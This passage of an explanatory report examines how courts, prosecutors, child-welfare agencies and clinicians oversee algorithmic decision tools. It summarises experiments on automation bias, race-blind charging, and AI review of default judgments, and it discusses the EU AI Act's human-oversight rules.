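| Recommenders who couldn't see the groups | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Recommenders who could | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Evaluators who couldn't see the groups | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Evaluators who could | 1.04 | 0.52 |

Everyone knew how the bias worked and earned a bonus for accuracy. Recommenders who could see the groups corrected almost half of the gap. Evaluators who could see the groups corrected none of it, even though they knew that the estimates they received came from recommenders who could not. Bohren and colleagues suggest that the evaluators may have overlooked this and assumed that the recommenders had already made the adjustment. These were paid online participants doing an abstract task, so prosecutors and judges might do better. But researchers could easily add a tool to the setup by showing a prediction based on the biased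 measure to the recommenders, the evaluators, both or neither.

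## Which oversight designs keep later stages able to correct?

In experiments, several oversight designs preserve people's ability to correct errors, but each has a drawback, and researchers have tested them only one stage at a time. An agency can limit who sees a tool's advice, delay the advice or change what it contains. It can also use a tool to search for errors from earlier stages, which has worked well in an early trial. Legal rules mostly give someone the power to reject a tool's output instead, but don't specify how that person will recognize when to use it.

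### Limiting the tool to one stage

With the numbers used in the chain model, 20 errors out of 100 remained when both reviewers saw the same tool, and 12 remained when only one of them saw it. Allegheny County and the Colorado county both used their scores only at the screening stage, so investigators formed their own view of each family.

Hiding the tool's output from later staff also deprives them of any help it would have given. In the Northampton County trial, agencies seemed to make better decisions about investigated children when supervisors had a score. The advice can also reach later staff indirectly. A judge who never sees a recommendation still sees the plea deal it shaped, so an office that uses this design also has to keep the tool's output out of memos and case notes.

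An agency could instead divide each case between AI and people. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) assume that an AI scores every aspect of a case and people have time to judge only a few. Their rule sends people to the aspects where the AI's scores don't track human judgment and where that judgment affects the outcome. Human input matters more where the AI gives nearly every case the same score than where it scores every case too high by the same amount, which is easy to adjust for. In tests on up to 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference, human input on three of ten aspects predicted reviewers' overall scores about as well as input on all ten. But the researchers worked from old reviews and used a language model to extract the human judgments, so nobody has tried the rule on live decisions. A prosecutor who reads only the parts of a file that a rule selects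 might also miss an important note elsewhere in it.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

Allegheny caseworkers write down a recommendation before they run the tool. This gives the supervisor an opinion the score could not have influenced and makes the caseworker think the case through.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people stop before they accept an AI's answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an agency that chooses software based on staff preference may pick a less effective design.

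Asking people to record a provisional answer before they see the AI's advice can also make them stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first therefore preserves people's mistakes as well as their corrections of the AI, and it is most useful where the AI is often wrong in ways that staff can recognize.

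People don't always stick to a decision they have recorded. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) studied prosecutors who recorded a preliminary charging decision from an edited police report, then decided again a day or two later with the whole file. They changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases (35%). They were responding to new evidence such as photos and video, which is a better reason to change one's mind than a model's opinion of the same report.

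### Race-blind charging

The editing in that pilot removed signs of race. Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to use a similar procedure, described in the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026). The prosecutor's office removes direct indications of the race of suspects, victims and witnesses from the police narrative. A prosecutor who doesn't know the removed facts decides whether the case should proceed. She then reviews the full file and chooses the charges. If she changes her decision about whether to charge, she must record why. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* says that the same prosecutor must do both reviews.

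In the pilot, software replaced names, neighborhoods, hair color and similar details with neutral labels, so that a prosecutor could still follow who did what. A member of the research team read pairs of edited reports. In each pair, only one report involved a Black suspect, and the reader identified it about 70% of the time. A model using only the alleged offense would have been right about 63% of the time. The editing had therefore removed most of the clues to race, although a model trained on the edited text did somewhat better than the human reader.

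The pilot had no clear effect on charging. Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases that had a blind first review and 52% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjusting for case type and prosecutor. The office had shown little racial disparity in charging beforehand, so there was little for blinding to remove. Prosecutors charged 68% of Hispanic suspects after a blind review and 51% without one, a raw difference worth watching in larger studies. The adjusted estimate was too imprecise to show whether blinding contributed to this difference, and the researchers inferred Hispanic ethnicity partly from names.

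Shaffer objects that blinding prosecutors to race stops them from offsetting earlier bias as well as from adding new bias. In North Carolina, the discount on Black defendants' old convictions came entirely from prosecutors who blamed racial disparities mainly on bias, and they couldn't apply it without knowing a defendant's race. Shaffer cites a French experiment by Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) in which anonymous résumés widened the gap in interviews and hiring, apparently because employers could no longer make allowances for minority applicants' weaker qualifications. Only 62% of the eligible firms took part, and these may have been the ones most inclined to make allowances. Shaffer adds that calling a process "race-blind" may persuade prosecutors and the public that any remaining disparity is deserved.

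How much of this applies to California depends on the stage at which prosecutors make corrections. The law hides race only at the first review, and only for the decision whether to charge at all. North Carolina prosecutors often spared a defendant prison by reducing a felony to a misdemeanor, and a California prosecutor can still do that at the second review, when she sees the full file. Shaffer's objection is much stronger against the policy she simulated, which required that similar files always receive similar charges. But California's law does make it harder for a prosecutor to drop a case because she has learned that the defendant is Black and distrusts his record. She has to put that reason in writing, and few prosecutors would want to defend it in court.

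In Poggio (2025), *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office makes a related complaint that bias has already affected who gets arrested before any software removes race from the file. Jeff Reisig, the district attorney of Yolo County, which adopted blind charging in 2021, agrees that the procedure won't fix everything. He calls it "a start" and says it has raised public trust. The Computational Policy Lab, which developed the software, similarly argues in *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* that blinding lets prosecutors show they have taken concrete steps toward fairness.

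These replies accept that old bias gets through, but they don't address the possibility that blinding removes corrections. A better defense is that many prosecutors add to disparities, as they did in New Orleans, and in offices where they do, blinding could prevent more harm than it causes. Shaffer accepts that the net effect depends on who the prosecutors are. An office could find out its own net effect by comparing its blind and final decisions by race, using data the law requires counties to collect.

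According to Poggio, prosecutors reported spending about 20% longer on cases with a blind review, and San Francisco estimated that it needed another $1.4 million and about seven more employees. In August 2026, the Commission on State Mandates ruled that the state must reimburse counties and cities for the new work. In 2024, Jackson County, Missouri, joined a randomized trial that should give a better estimate of the effect on charging.

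### Describing a risk without prescribing an action

A tool can show people its findings and leave the decision to them. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested this design in *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (2022). In their experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians read summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, and chose for each call whether to send medical help or call the police.

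Without advice, participants' choices did not depend on the man's race or religion. The researchers then added advice from a model they had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men. When the advice was an instruction to call the police, participants followed it and treated those men worse. When the same model's advice only flagged a risk of violence, their choices stayed about as even-handed as without it.

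The Kentucky bail study supports the distinction between flagging a case and recommending a decision, since advice to release people changed judges' decisions even though the judges already had the risk level. A flag also makes it harder for an official to avoid blame, because she can't say she was following the tool's recommendation.

But wrong descriptions can do harm too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100 but never recommended a treatment. When its scores were wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians without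 AI.

The difference is probably how much remains to be decided. A flag for violence leaves open whether the police would make things better or worse, whereas a high score for pneumonia nearly settles whether to give antibiotics. Daniel Hale's prosecutor still has to decide what to charge after reading that he has a 38% chance of a new arrest. But if a tool repeats the officer's mistake and describes the incident as a forced entry, the felony charge follows even without a recommendation.

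Leaving out recommendations also removes the good ones. In Kentucky, advice to release low-risk defendants helped judges make releases that fear of blame had discouraged.

### Withholding predictions that may be wrong

If wrong predictions mislead people, a tool could withhold those that are likely to be wrong. Developers who simulate this design usually assume that people will then decide as they would have without a tool. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption. They showed some clinicians all of the model's scores. For the others, they replaced only the wrong scores with a message that the model "defers to you."

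| Where the AI was wrong | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong score. Missing a treatment is the worse mistake if an untreated infection does more harm than unnecessary antibiotics, as it often does. Overall accuracy was lower (55% against 62%), which could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

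Clinicians may have taken the lack of a model output as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. The visible scores may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Experience with decision-support tools seemed to help: among clinicians who had used one before, missed treatments were 2 percentage points above the level without AI, compared with 13 points among the rest. The researchers treat that comparison as exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

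The same reaction would be a problem for a later check in a chain, because a reviewer who reads "no recommendation" as "no problem" will leave the upstream decision alone even if it is wrong. Withholding all the advice on a doubtful case might be safer than withholding part of it. In an earlier wildlife identification experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite, withholding an AI's whole answer reduced the harm from its errors.

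The clinicians' experiment also favored this design, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. Without those diagnoses, a real tool would have to rely on something like its own confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions ranging from science to detecting deception. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer instead.

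### Showing the case for and against

A tool can also set out arguments for several answers without choosing one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with people reporting illegal posts. EU law requires online platforms to let users report such posts with reasons. Participants had to choose which provision of German criminal law a post broke.

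The 450 participants worked through an invented social media feed. One group got a single suggested provision with a short explanation, another got arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI. For each person with AI, the researchers set the tool to be right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

| | One suggestion | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
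| Correct when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain when the AI was wrong is large, while the 5-point loss when it was right could be chance. If both figures are accurate, the for-and-against display produces more correct reports whenever the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. It helped most when the AI made a plausible mistake by suggesting a closely related provision, and less when the suggestion was plainly irrelevant. Prosecutors need most help with plausible mistakes, because a case overcharged as burglary usually resembles one.

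People who saw the for-and-against display gave no better written reasons than participants without any AI. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of them asked for severe action, such as removing the post, compared with 81% of people who saw one suggestion, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published comparison shows which display works better when the AI is wrong, but not whether either is better than having no AI in those cases.

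Xu and colleagues did compare people with and without help, using a simpler display. On 191 questions where GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence, participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the model answered correctly, where participants' accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Seeing alternatives mainly helped people accept good advice, and it is unclear whether it helped them catch bad advice.

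The two results are compatible because a balanced display can mislead people less than a single recommendation and still add little to what they would have noticed on their own. The display also has to include the right alternative. If every argument about Hale's case comes from the officer's report, the tool can present both sides of the burglary charge and still omit that the lock was already broken.

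### Asking for reasons either way

Agencies commonly ask for a written reason only when an official departs from the advice. Virginia's pretrial officers have to justify an override to the court, and ICE officers have to explain a disagreement to a supervisor. Agreeing takes no extra work, so a tired official has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the case. An agency could remove this difference in effort by asking for a short reason whether the official agrees or disagrees.

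Nobody seems to have tested this rule directly. The nearest evidence is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid. This suggests people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result, whichever way they decide.

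The race-blind pilot shows that a one-sided rule doesn't always stop people from changing their decisions. Prosecutors had to explain only the decisions they changed, and they still changed more than a third. But the rule may have influenced their initial decisions. They first recommended charges in 68% of cases and finally charged in 57%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that unsure prosecutors initially chose "charge" to avoid having to explain later why they turned a dismissal into a charge.

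Writing two reasons per case takes longer than writing one, and staff may soon start pasting in stock phrases. In the content-reporting experiment, better decisions did not come with better explanations, so an auditor can't judge the quality of a decision from the explanation alone. Supervisors would also have to read the reasons for agreeing, because an audit that sampled only releases, like the one at ICE, would leave agreement the safer choice for staff.

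### A tool that looks for upstream errors

The designs so far try to limit the damage from advice. A tool can instead help a later stage do its job of checking whether an earlier claim is true.

Courts need this help with debt cases. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit over an unpaid debt, the company that sued can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's review may be the only check on the company's claim. The court's attorneys have an average of four minutes to check a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements.

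*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgments to debt buyers, companies that buy old debts and collect on them. In 4% of cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, for example because the time limit for suing had passed. In 10%, the company had asked for too much money. In a separate random sample of 92 requests, six had major defects and the court had rejected none of them, which comes close to measuring how often a later stage catches errors.

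The researchers then built an assistant with GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file before reporting whether the company has met the requirement. The reviewer can click through to each quotation in the original document.

The test involved 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and reviewed up to 12 cases each. The students used the assistant in half of the reviews. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. The table also shows how many defects the students caught, calculated from the published rates.

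| Requirement | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, aided | Defects caught, unaided | Defects caught, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
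| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | No defects | No defects |
| Sworn statement | 97% | 99% | No defects | No defects |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The assistant cut errors by 47%, 62% and 48% in the first three rows, and these accuracy gains are statistically significant. The requirements in those rows make a reviewer search many pages for a particular fact. Tracing who has owned a debt takes more reasoning, and the accuracy gain for that requirement was less certain.

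Across all the requirements, students caught 67 of 89 defects (75%) on their own and 75 (84%) with the assistant. Six of the eight extra catches came from the last row, where accuracy hardly changed because students also raised more false alarms. In the address row, accuracy rose by 7 points, but only because students stopped rejecting valid claims, and they caught one defect fewer. A court that wants to protect defendants should care more about the defect columns than about accuracy. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers warn against reading much into them.

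Students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted a few where unaided students got the answer right. This harm was smaller than the benefit from the assistant's correct recommendations.

The effect in a real court is hard to predict. The students had 10 minutes per case and a checklist, and even without the assistant they rejected 8 of the 11 requests with major defects. Court staff have less time and have caught fewer defects, so they have more to gain from the assistant. But with less time to check the quotations, they could also be more likely to accept a wrong answer. Worledge and colleagues see the result as grounds for a trial in the court itself.

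The assistant reads only what the company filed. It can find a payment date that contradicts the company's own records, but if the records consistently name the wrong person, it will find nothing wrong. A similar tool would have helped Hale, but only because the partner's note was in the file and contradicted the officer's report. To catch an error that nothing in the file contradicts, a later stage needs outside evidence, such as the body-camera footage that helped correct cases in North Carolina. If a clerk and a judge both used the same assistant, both could miss the defects it overlooked.

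### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems, which include many tools for policing, border control, courts and public benefits. Companies must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Another article requires the organizations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

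These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses the act lists, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, so the people most at risk from a false match may not get this protection.

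Even where the check applies, its value depends on what the two reviewers look at. Suppose each reviewer confirms 40% of false matches. Both would confirm 16% of them if their errors were unrelated, but about 35% if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. The errors of two officers who compare the same blurry still with the same license photo could easily be that correlated. A second opinion of that kind did not protect Robert Williams in Detroit.

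A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is more relevant to multi-stage decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. The court held that producing the score is itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

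Under the ruling, an agency can't escape the rules just by placing a person after the algorithm. Counselors in Polish job centers changed the category their tool assigned in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, so by the same reasoning a tool like that might well count as the decision-maker. But the court did not say how much reliance is too much, and override rates alone can't settle that question. A separate EU directive, rather than the GDPR, governs most police and criminal court work, so the ruling would not directly cover a prosecutor's charging tool.

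These rules require almost none of the tested designs. Article 14 requires companies to guard against automation bias but doesn't specify how. A company could probably comply by showing one prominent recommendation with a warning and an override button, although the experiments suggest that a for-and-against display or a recorded first judgment would protect more corrections. California's blind first review comes closest to a legal mandate for a tested design, but it is meant to hide race rather than a model's advice. California also requires police to keep AI drafts of reports, which preserves evidence that a later stage could use.

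### Does a right to override excuse a bad tool?

Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's advice and often override it for bad reasons. He also argued that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human in charge. When something goes wrong, he says, front-line workers get the blame instead of the officials who bought the tool.

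ICE shows what he means, since its officers formally kept the final decision while the number of releases halved.

People can sometimes catch a tool's errors, so the first argument is too broad if it means that they can't. Allegheny workers investigated high-risk families even when a fault had hidden the warning, and the Dane County judge did better than the tool. Green is right that such results can't be assumed, since most of the bail judges in another city made worse predictions when they overrode their tool. People's ability to correct a tool depends on their information, their workload and what happens to them when they disagree with it.

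Crootof, Kaminski and Price offer a different reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A person in the process may be there to correct errors, but also to give reasons, treat someone with dignity or slow a decision down. A person who catches few errors might still do one of these other jobs well. They argue that lawmakers should specify the job, because each needs a different design. This answers Green only in part, because someone whom the police have wrongly charged needs a correction more than a courteous explanation.

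Green's second argument is harder to test, because nobody has measured how many bad tools agencies would have rejected if they had no oversight rule to rely on. Australia's plan for disability budgets suggests that abolishing the right to override would not solve the problem either.

Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way the agency claims. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. This would take longer than adding an override button, but an agency could gather much of the evidence by planting errors in test files and counting how many its staff catch.
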